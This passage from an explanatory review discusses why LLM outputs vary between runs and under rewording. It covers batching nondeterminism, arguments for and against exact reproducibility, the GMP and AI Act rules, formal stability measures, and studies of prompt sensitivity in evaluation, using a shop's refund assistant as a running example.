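Much of this variation is probably ordinary sampling. Eight of the deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without a reasoning phase. Its label still changed on four prompts through one route and on none through the other, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference in full outputs, 31 prompts against 2, is too large to be chance.

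A test on Suzuki's own server isolates the effect of batching. Eight programs sent the prompts to Gemma 4 at the same time. With batch invariance switched on, all 350 outputs were identical to those produced when requests were sent one at a time. With it switched off and everything else the same, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on five. Suzuki is the study's only author and works for the company that built this system, so an independent repetition would be useful. But the on-off comparison is simple, and it agrees with He's result.

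Testing on only one day can also miss changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its label for one or two prompts, depending on the route, changed between the first day and the second. The model's name stayed the same.

Coqueret and colleagues conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible with proprietary models accessed over the internet. One cause of variation they list is expert routing, in which some models send each token through only a few of their many component networks. Running an open model locally gives researchers more control, but the result still depends on all the hardware and software involved. Suzuki likewise found that outputs changed with the type of GPU and the serving program's scheduling settings.

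Local control does not guarantee identical output either. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, an open model on a local server took different actions in response to identical requests at temperature zero. The hosted services, unlike the local server, offered no way to set a temperature or seed. Providers can also withdraw hosted models. During the study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider withdrew one model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

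*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a measure of the randomness that remains when the temperature is set to zero. This measure could help customers compare providers without inspecting their servers.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and for replication packages, the files that let others check a study, with guidance for authors and journals' data editors. For generative models, they ask researchers to report the exact model version, prompt, temperature and sampling settings, software, and date of access. They also recommend releasing the data and, where possible, the code, and running each task several times. Current practice falls well short of this. In *ReproEvalCard*,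 Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps.

### The case for identical output

Four activities seem to call for exact reproducibility, but they depend on it to different degrees.

The simplest argument for exact reproducibility is that it helps with debugging, because an engineer needs to see a failure again to fix it. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a valid return in 1% of runs. An engineer would need 100 runs on average to see one refusal. After a repair, she would need about 300 runs without a refusal to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1%. If the server is deterministic and the shop has saved the input, configuration and seed, she can reproduce the customer's refusal in one run. This is a strong argument, but a single successful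 rerun after the repair covers only that input and seed.

If a deterministic system's output changes, something relevant must have changed, and an engineer who altered only one thing since the last run knows what it was. A random system's output can differ even when nothing has changed, so a single difference doesn't show that anything has. If the assistant used to approve a certain return in 95% of runs and an update has lowered this to 90%, the shop needs about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

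Suzuki argues that when a medical device manufacturer edits a document or replaces a model, it needs to know which individual assessments the change affected, which can't be determined from average scores. Suzuki therefore built a system that is deterministic at every stage, including reading scanned pages and searching for relevant passages. The system assessed 776 combinations of device and requirement. Repeated runs matched at every stage, even after interruptions, on another machine with the same type of GPU, and on a later day.

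Still, a changed output shows only that the alteration had an effect, which may be trivial. If the shop corrects a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions, hundreds of replies may change in harmless ways. Someone has to read the replies, or a program has to extract the decisions from them, before the shop knows whether any customer is worse off.

The auditing argument for exact reproducibility is that auditors need to check what a decision was based on. One of Suzuki's examples involves a requirement to test at least two glucose meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a study with ten meters and chose "Satisfied". In another, it cited a different study in the same document and chose "Not satisfied". An auditor who reran the request could not tell which assessment the human expert had seen.

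However, the company could simply save the assessment. A saved copy shows what the expert saw, whether or not the model would produce it again. Rerunning a deterministic system also checks that the saved copy is genuine and that the recorded configuration produced it. This check is useful, but it is hard to keep possible. Manufacturers have to keep these records for at least ten years, and a rerun at the end of that period would require the same model, software and type of GPU. Suzuki claims only that byte-level reproducibility is a strong and testable condition for audits, and says that it is neither a legal requirement nor enough to validate a system.

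In research, replication can mean checking whether the published numbers follow from the model's outputs, or running the experiment again. Saved outputs are enough for the first check. For example, the public files for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) include every raw response, so a reader can recalculate every number offline and for free. Repeating the experiment with the live models would cost about $139 and would not give identical responses.

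The other check is whether the finding would hold if someone repeated the experiment. An identical rerun is weak evidence of this. If a second researcher uses the same prompt, model and seed on a deterministic server, she gets the same draw from the model's distribution, including any luck in it, so she would learn more from new draws.

### The case against identity as a measure of quality

These arguments are about what people can do with a deterministic system, not whether it behaves well. Determinism guarantees the same output when an input is repeated, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how the system handles slightly different inputs. Joshi and colleagues report that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed on paraphrases and other variants.

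A system can repeat its output when given the same input, keep the same decision when the input is reworded, do both, or do neither. In these examples, the customer bought the headphones 20 days ago and is entitled to a refund.

| | Stable under rewording | Unstable under rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Each wording always gets the same reply, and every reply approves the refund. | "Can I return these?" always gets an approval. "Is it possible to send these back?" always gets a refusal. |
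| Random | Replies differ in phrasing from run to run, but practically all of them approve the refund, whatever the customer's wording. | The first wording gets an approval in 95% of runs, and the second in 60%. |

The random, stable assistant serves customers better than the deterministic, unstable one, but a test for exact reproducibility ranks it lower. Repeated testing can also miss the deterministic assistant's fault. If the shop's engineers try only the first wording, a thousand repetitions will all be correct, but customers who use the second wording will be refused every time.

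Stability under rewording is not enough either. An assistant that decided each refund request by tossing a coin would be equally likely to approve it under any wording, but its decisions would vary too much between runs of the same wording.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that determinism does harm. They distinguish three goals: bitwise determinism, a stable distribution of outputs (distributional reproducibility), and stable meaning (semantic stability). They think developers should prioritize the last two. One reason is that deterministic tests underestimate rare dangerous outputs, which only appear when a tester takes many samples and varies the prompt. Another is that methods that sample several chains of reasoning and vote among the answers get worse when every chain has to be the same.

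Both objections apply more to greedy decoding than to determinism. A developer can sample a hundred chains of reasoning with different seeds on a deterministic server and reproduce all of them exactly. The warning about rare outputs holds when a developer tests a model with greedy decoding but releases it with sampling, because the tested system differs from the released one. If the released model also uses greedy decoding, testing a prompt doesn't miss rare outputs for that prompt, and the remaining risk comes from untested prompts.

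Their point about exploits is stronger. Predictability can help an attacker as well as an auditor, because determinism makes an exploit dependable once someone has found it. If a particular sentence persuades a deterministic assistant to refund a purchase from last year, it will work for everyone who copies it from a forum. With a random assistant it might work one time in five, though this offers little protection because customers can try again.

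### Official rules

The clearest official demand for identical output is in the draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The draft, published for consultation in July 2025, is a proposed addition to the European rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it accepts only AI models that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". Models with probabilistic output "should not be used" there, so the draft excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications. In less critical work, qualified staff would have to make sure that a language model's outputs are suitable.

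The conclusion does not quite follow from the definition. Suzuki's system, which is built on a language model, returned identical outputs for identical inputs on a fixed configuration, so it would meet the definition. The draft would still exclude it by name.

Several other requirements in the draft have little to do with identical outputs. The test data must cover "all common and rare variations" of the input, which is closer to testing stability. Manufacturers should consider letting a model mark a case as "undecided" when its confidence is very low, to signal a possible failure. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a trade-press article (Drapeau, 2026), lists these validation requirements among the main difficulties for language models. For example, a manufacturer has to prove that the test data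 was not used in training, but often cannot know what a language model's training data contained.

The ban may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the annex on June 30 and July 1, 2026. According to its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, and whether there are any critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22*, a software vendor's guide to the rules, still described the text as a consultation draft.

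Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Because the consistency requirement applies to performance, an assistant could satisfy it even if its phrasing varies. An assistant that always repeats the same mistake could fail the accuracy requirement.

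The US federal rules on electronic records that Suzuki cites require companies to validate their systems for "consistent intended performance", among other things. This wording also allows variation if the intended performance does. The Food and Drug Administration's draft advice to quantify repeatability and reproducibility implies that the agency doesn't expect every output to be identical.

### Where identity is a reasonable demand

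Exact reproducibility is worth the effort when someone will treat any difference between outputs as evidence. An engineer checking whether a new version of the serving software has changed a model's calculations needs the old and new outputs to match exactly, because even a difference that looks harmless could point to a bug. A manufacturer that has to trace the effect of one edited document through hundreds of assessments also needs exact reproducibility. Both control the server and can keep the model, GPU type and settings fixed throughout the comparison.

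A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't ensure identical text. It can instead save every input and output, record the model version and settings, and measure how much the answers vary.

The shop can also move some decisions out of the language model. Ordinary software can look up the purchase date, count the days since then and calculate the refund from the order record. For the same order and returns policy, that software should give the same eligibility decision and refund amount every time. The assistant's message to the customer can then vary in wording, as long as it states the result correctly.

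## What stability under small input changes means

Customers rarely ask the same question in the same words. To test whether the assistant is stable under such changes, an engineer has to decide which changes to include, how to measure their effect on answers that already vary between runs, and how large an effect to accept.

### Perturbations, a distance and a bound

Let $M(x)$ be the model's distribution of outputs for prompt $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of altered prompts that should get the same answer. For the headphones question, $A(x)$ might contain rewordings, versions with typing errors and versions that open with a greeting. Given a distance $D$ between distributions and a bound $\varepsilon$, the model is stable at $x$ if

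$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } A(x).$$

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) similarly defines a system's sensitivity to a perturbation as how much the perturbation changes the system's output distribution.

The word "every" makes the condition strict. If 99 rewordings have no effect and one turns a certain approval into a certain refusal, the average distance is only 0.01, but the model still fails the condition. Testing can show that a model is unstable, but it can't prove that the model is stable, because nobody can try every rewording.

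One choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write as

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a} |P(a) - Q(a)|,$$

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes $a$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. Suppose the assistant approves the headphones return in 95% of runs with one wording and 85% with another. Then

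$$D_{\mathrm{tv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.95 - 0.85| + |0.05 - 0.15|\big) = 0.10.$$

Out of every 100 customers who are entitled to a refund, the assistant refuses ten more with the second wording.

Comparing one reply to the first wording with one reply to the second would not reveal this. Those two replies disagree 18.5% of the time, but two replies to the second wording disagree 25.5% of the time.

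The distance also depends on which outputs count as the same. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. If nothing else changes, the distance between the two distributions of phrases is 0.25. The combined probability of an urgent response is 0.60 for both prompts, so the distance between the distributions of meanings is zero.

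Grouping outputs can shrink the total variation distance but never increase it because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, processing the outcomes further cannot break a bound that already holds. The assistant's decisions are therefore at least as stable as the full text of its replies, and they can be stable even when the text changes completely.

Total variation is a poor guide to rare outcomes. Suppose the assistant mistakenly refunds an entire order in 0.1% of runs with one wording and 2% with another. The distance is only 0.019, although the error is twenty times as common with the second wording. Dwork and colleagues also consider a distance based on ratios, the largest value of $|\ln(P(a)/Q(a))|$ over all outcomes. By this measure, the change in mistaken refunds is 3.0, which is larger than the 1.1 for the drop in approvals from 95% to 85%.

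### Similar cases, similar outcomes

Dwork and colleagues were writing about companies that classify people, such as a bank choosing which credit card to show a visitor to its website. Their principle is that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar treatment. If $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for person $x$, and $d(x,y)$ measures how much two people differ for that task, the principle becomes

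$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Its bound grows as the cases become less alike, rather than staying fixed. For two prompts, it would require identical output distributions at distance 0, allow them to differ by up to 0.10 at distance 0.1, and allow any difference at distance 1.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing $d$. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected it to come from outside the company, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organization, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. At the returns desk, purchases made 29 and 30 days ago should be at distance 0, because both are within the limit, while purchases made 30 and 31 days ago should be at distance 1, even though both pairs are one day apart.

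A classifier can satisfy the condition and still be useless. Dwork and colleagues note that some classifier always satisfies it, because a classifier can give everybody the same distribution of outcomes. Among the classifiers that meet the condition, they therefore look for the one that best serves the company's purpose.

### When a change is small

Counting changed characters is a poor way to measure the size of an edit. Changing "20 days" to "40 days" replaces one character but can change the correct answer, and adding "do not" to "Please cancel my return" reverses the request. A rewording such as "Got some headphones off you not quite three weeks back, any chance of my money back?" shares few words with the original question but should get the same answer.

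That last message is also vaguer than the original. This doesn't matter with a 30-day limit, but it would if the limit were 19 days. So whether a perturbation preserves meaning depends on the decision as well as on the two texts. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a study of 23 models, uses a stricter definition. It requires perturbations to preserve truth-conditional meaning, so the new sentence must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. The researchers had a language model swap words for synonyms, leave technical terms alone, and list every substitution. These instructions make changes in meaning less likely, but someone still has to check the results.

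*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) shows how much that check can matter. The study tested automated scoring of job interviews with groups of three artificial answers, which were meant to contain the same evidence of competence in a standard, a conversational and a concise style. In the final test, an AI-assisted check classed only 46 of the 72 groups as equivalent, 25 as not equivalent and one as uncertain. A tester who assumed that the answers in every group were equivalent might have blamed the scoring system for responding to real differences.

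Alsayed also points out that communication can be a job requirement. An interviewer who wants to know whether a programmer can find a bug should ignore a rambling style, but in an interview for a customer support job, the same rambling may be evidence about the candidate. Whether a rewording is a relevant change therefore depends on the job.

Even with sensible perturbations, an unstable answer can still be right. Alsayed added a rule that withheld recommendations unless all three versions in an equivalent group led to the same firm recommendation. In the final test, the rule withheld 11 more recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference answers. Those ten came from five groups in which two versions had led to "advance" and the third to "defer". The rule did better in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld had disagreed with the reference answers. Since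 the reference answers were also AI-assisted, neither result shows how the rule would perform in real hiring.

### Invariance and sensitivity

An assistant that approves every return is perfectly stable, so researchers pair edits that should not change the answer with edits that should. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software with both kinds of edit. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the prediction, such as a typing error or a different place name, while its directional expectation tests make changes that should move the prediction in a known direction.

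Their examples include software that rates how positive a tweet is. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should not change the rating, but Google's commercial model failed 20.8% of these tests. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed a rise of up to 0.1, which Google's model exceeded in 34.6% of tests. These results date from 2019 and concern much simpler models than today's, but the method still applies. Neither type of test requires labeled answers, so the shop could run both on old customer messages. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after a harmless edit will pass an invariance test.

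*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, which do use correct answers. An expert takes a test question and makes small edits that usually change the correct answer. For example, one item reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the expert changes "once" to "before", which reverses the order of events. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item right. This is much harder than getting most items right. A model that is correct on 90% of items, with independent errors, would get all four items in a set right only 66% of the time.

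Gardner and colleagues define these sets by a distance between inputs, but they rely on expert judgment rather than a formula to measure it. They recommend that experts write the edits without looking at a model's answers, because seeing them would bias the test toward that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing them shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but a model can pass and still have a wrong boundary because the experts cannot cover every nearby input.

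Making a model more stable can also make it less sensitive to changes that should alter its output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers trained to ignore small malicious changes to the input. Some had a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size could alter the prediction. However, some changes below that size did alter the correct class, according to human judges, so the proof guaranteed a wrong answer. The mistake was to define the allowed changes by size without regard to meaning.

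Reporting the two properties separately makes sense. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Its invariance error is the average change in the score when the caption is paraphrased. For captions with a wrong object, color or number, it reports the average drop in the score and how often the original caption scores higher, where 50% is chance. The shop could similarly report the distance between the answers to two wordings of the 20-day question, which should be close to 0, and between the answers to the 20-day and 40-day questions, which should be close to 1. It would still need to check accuracy, because an assistant that refused at 20 days and approved at 40 would get the same two scores as a perfect one.

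### A chain of small edits

Suppose the shop demanded that no small edit of any kind should change the assistant's behavior much. No useful assistant could meet that demand. Take a series of prompts $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a small edit of the one before, such that the assistant is certain to approve the first and certain to refuse the last. The total variation distance between the two ends is 1. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the direct one, so

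$$1 = D_{\mathrm{tv}}(M(x_0), M(x_n)) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{tv}}(M(x_{i-1}), M(x_i)).$$

If $n$ distances add up to at least 1, one of them must be at least $1/n$. For a deterministic assistant that answers only yes or no, each distance is either 0 or 1, so the answer must flip at some step.

Getting from 20 days to 40 one day at a time takes 20 edits, so at least one edit must shift the distribution by 0.05 or more. An assistant that spread the change evenly would approve 50% of returns at 30 days and 45% at 31. If customers' purchases were spread evenly over those 21 days, it would decide about 24% of cases wrongly. The correct assistant approves every return up to 30 days and refuses every return from 31 days on, so its entire shift happens in one edit. Changing "20" directly to "40" is also a single edit, so with $n = 1$ that edit has to produce the entire shift.

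The argument rules out stability under all small edits, but not under edits that preserve meaning. If every edit in a chain preserves the correct answer, the first and last inputs have the same correct answer, and the assistant never has to change its answer. A developer therefore can't use the argument to excuse a refusal caused by a rewording. The argument also doesn't excuse a change of answer in the wrong place, such as between 27 and 28 days.

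Vague rules are harder. Suppose the shop accepts only goods "in good condition", and each message in a chain mentions one more tiny scratch. No single scratch seems to change the right answer, but a thousand do. If a tester treats every added scratch as meaning-preserving but also expects approval at the start of the chain and refusal at the end, no assistant can pass. The shop could set a sharp limit or let the assistant refer borderline cases to an employee. With referrals, a deterministic assistant would still have to change its answer somewhere, but it could move from approval to referral and later from referral to refusal, so two nearly identical customers would never get opposite decisions.

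### Agreement across paraphrases

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose a simple measure of stability under rewording. The tester writes $k$ paraphrases of a prompt $x$, gets one answer to each with greedy decoding, and finds the share that give the most common answer. If $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase $i$, the paraphrase consistency is

$$\mathrm{PC@}k(x) = \frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}.$$

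Semantic Stability is the average paraphrase consistency over all prompts in a test. If the assistant approves a return with seven of ten wordings and refuses it with three, its paraphrase consistency is 0.7. The score can't fall below 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, but ten different answers to an open question would give 0.1. Scores from different types of question are therefore not comparable.

Flouro and Chadwick applied the measure to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, before and after compression. The compression method removes some of the model's parameters in stages and trains what is left to imitate a larger model.

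| Parameters removed | Semantic Stability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% |
| 14.9% | 51.8% |
| 32.1% | 55.9% |
| 45.7% | 46.4% |
| 61.8% | 51.4% |

The definition is useful, but Flouro and Chadwick also conclude that moderate compression makes a model more reliable, and their evidence for this is weak. In their other results, removing 32% of the parameters raised Semantic Stability only from 29.6% to 31.6% on 50 arithmetic prompts with ten paraphrases each, and lowered it from 44.0% to 23.2% on 50 factual prompts. The table's figures cannot be averages of these two sets, because the original model's 23.8% is lower than both of its scores here and the compressed model's 55.9% is higher than both of its scores. Some of the arithmetic improvement may also come from more consistent formatting, since Flouro and Chadwick say that the original model's answers varied in format. They did the work at a company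 that has applied for a patent.

One of their examples shows why the consistency score should be read alongside accuracy. When they asked for the largest planet, the original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its paraphrase consistency was 0.20. The compressed model gave the same wrong answer, "the largest planet is the sun", six times out of ten and scored 0.60.

Flouro and Chadwick use greedy decoding to remove sampling noise, but this also hides the probabilities. A rewording that lowers the probability of approval from 51% to 49% flips the greedy answer, though the distance is only 0.02, while a drop from 95% to 55% leaves the answer the same at a distance of 0.40. A shop whose assistant samples its replies would therefore learn little from a greedy test about how often customers get refusals. In *How Stable is the Next Token?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose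 measuring how close a model is to such a flip with the Token Constraint Bound, the largest disturbance to the model's internal state that leaves its preferred next token essentially unchanged.

Accuracy can stay the same after a rewording while individual answers change, just as it can between two runs. Suppose the shop asks its assistant 100 questions, rewords them all and asks again:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
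|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after rewording, even though 20 answers changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticizes most earlier work on rewording for using aggregate scores, which hide these changes in individual answers, or for testing only multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

### Telling a rewording from chance

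If the assistant samples its replies, some of those 20 answers might have changed even if the shop had repeated the original questions. Rauba and colleagues designed a test that accounts for this variation. The tester collects $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one, and turns each response into an embedding. Comparing the original responses with one another gives a set of similarity scores that reflects ordinary variation between runs. Comparing the original responses with the altered ones gives a second set. If the alteration has no effect, the two sets should be similar. The difference between them, which they call $\omega$, estimates the size of the effect.

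Because $\omega$ will rarely be exactly zero even when nothing has changed, the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. In the later version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) pool all $2k$ responses, then many times deal them at random into two groups and recalculate $\omega$. The p-value is essentially the share of these shuffles that give an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one. The 2024 version assumed that a tester could shuffle the similarity scores. The later version explains that this is not safe, because each response contributes to many scores and so the scores are correlated.

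The same shuffling works for decisions to approve or refuse. Suppose the assistant approves the return in 19 of 20 runs with one wording and 17 of 20 with another. Randomly splitting the 36 approvals and four refusals into two groups of 20 produces a gap at least this large about 60% of the time, so the runs provide no evidence that the wording matters. With 190 and 170 approvals in 200 runs each, only one or two shuffles in a thousand would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The shop would need about 140 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between approval rates of 95% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level.

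In the 2024 version, Rauba and colleagues tested paraphrases on several older models. The share of paraphrases with a significant effect was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 35% for SmolLM-135M, a tiny open model. At the 5% significance level, about one harmless paraphrase in twenty should look significant by chance, so the GPT-3.5 result is what a perfectly stable model would produce. The problem with shuffling scores makes these figures somewhat less reliable, and GPT-4's varied widely between repetitions of the experiment. Testing more paraphrases also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 harmless paraphrases, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% if the tests are independent. The usual remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which requires more runs.

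A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the assistant is stable. In the example with 20 runs of each wording, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 30 percentage points. To claim that the assistant meets a bound of 0.10, the shop would have to show that every plausible gap is within that bound. But with enough runs, even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point becomes statistically significant, although no customer would notice it.

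The test can also miss a large change. Rauba and colleagues say that it detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores, so an embedding that places "you can return them" close to "you can't return them" would weaken it. The test also uses only the variation among the original responses as its baseline, which can hide a change. Suppose the assistant has one fixed reply for approvals and one for refusals, and approves half the time with the original wording but always with the new one. Two original replies match half the time, and so do an original and a new reply, so $\omega$ is close to zero although the total variation distance is 0.50. Running the test again with the two wordings swapped would reveal the change, because the new replies always match one another.

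The 2025 version also combines the test with the distinction between invariance and sensitivity. Rauba and colleagues asked models for heart disease advice while varying the patient descriptions. Control perturbations, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while target perturbations, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group, should change it. The false positive rate is the share of control perturbations with a significant effect, and the true positive rate is the same share for target perturbations. The best model depended on how many false positives the user would accept. Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when the false positive rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B had the highest when it was 5%.

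## What experiments find when prompts are reworded

In 2023, a language model's accuracy on a single task could vary by up to 76 percentage points depending only on the prompt's layout. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, and in at least one kind of test, rewording hardly affects some recent models. The results are hard to compare because the tasks, perturbations and scoring have changed since 2023 along with the models.

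### Layout alone

The 76-point figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied small details of prompt formatting. A prompt might introduce a text with "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", separate its parts with a line break or two vertical bars, and label the answer options (A), [A] or with Roman numerals. They wrote rules that generate such layouts without changing the meaning, and applied them to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The prompts also contained a few solved examples, which stayed the same across layouts.

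Their measure, the performance spread, is the gap between the best and the worst layout. If $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with layout $p_i$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i).$$

The models were Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, all long out of date. The 76-point spread occurred with the middle-sized Llama 2, which has 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5's largest spread was 56 points. These are the most extreme cases. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread across models and numbers of examples was only 7.5 points.

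The gap between the best and worst layouts grows as researchers try more of them. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of ten layouts will be about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Variation of this size can still change which model scores higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other led by at least 2 points with a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

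A prompt layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the range of results across several plausible layouts.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by checking whether the correct option had the highest probability among the valid options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods of this kind create much of the sensitivity that researchers attribute to the model. One of their prompts tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" and then its choice. A program that compares the probabilities of the letters A to D at the very start of the reply is comparing them where the model is about to write "I". Programs that check written answers can be just as rigid. One common method counts the words that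 an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding to test seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Where a conventional scoring method existed, they scored the answers both with it and with a judge, a second language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the response and checked whether the response matched the correct answer.

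The largest contrast was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which cannot be right, because twelve values with that standard deviation can lie at most about 2.5 points apart. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

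The rankings became steadier too. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation for the same models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

The problem comes from poor scoring, and good automatic scoring can avoid it. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognizes equivalent formulas produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of about 0.96 for both.

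Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a close relative of the models in the 2023 study. Switching to the judge cut the model's standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. The scoring method could therefore explain a good part of the earlier spreads. Hua and colleagues did not test this directly, because they used their own templates and did not rerun the 2023 layouts.

Hua and colleagues' check with human graders supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But for the other 27%, whether the model got the question right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%.

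On ARC-Challenge it was 14%, although the same model's overall accuracy had varied by only half a point, so gains and losses on individual questions must have nearly cancelled out. The study therefore gives good evidence that average scores and rankings are steadier than people had thought, but weaker evidence that individual answers are.

### Summaries and searches at work

Scoring with a judge does not always remove the sensitivity. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) used one in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* and still found large effects for some models. They work at ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, and they tested eleven models on tasks typical of its customers: summarizing support cases and chats, answering questions from reference documents, and extracting details such as names and categories from requests. The material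 came from 420 artificial IT problems.

The score works in two steps. A judge, GPT-4.1, first compares the response to the original prompt with the response to the altered one, and rates them as the same in content, slightly different or very different. Content Delta is the share of pairs that differ. For those pairs, Bogavelli and colleagues compare the quality of the two responses on measures such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Quality Delta is the share of the differing pairs for which at least one quality measure changed. The overall score is

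$$1 - (\Delta_{\text{content}} \times \Delta_{\text{quality}}),$$

usually multiplied by 100. The product is the share of all pairs in which both the content and a quality rating changed, so a score of 90 means that this happened in 10% of pairs.

They also ran identical prompts twice, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. This is the right comparison because it shows how much the outputs vary without any perturbation.

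| What changed | Average score | Drop from identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 | – |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone, paraphrase and similar edits | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Output format, such as JSON instead of free text | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, output in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Whole prompt in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the sections in the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

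The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2, the best overall, scored 93.3 with identical prompts and 90.7 with spelling and similar edits, so most of its measured inconsistency was present even when the prompt did not change. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst, fell from 92.8 to 76.2 with the same edits and to 53.4 with mixed languages. Size was a poor predictor of rank, since Ministral 3 8B, which is the same size as this Llama model, came third.

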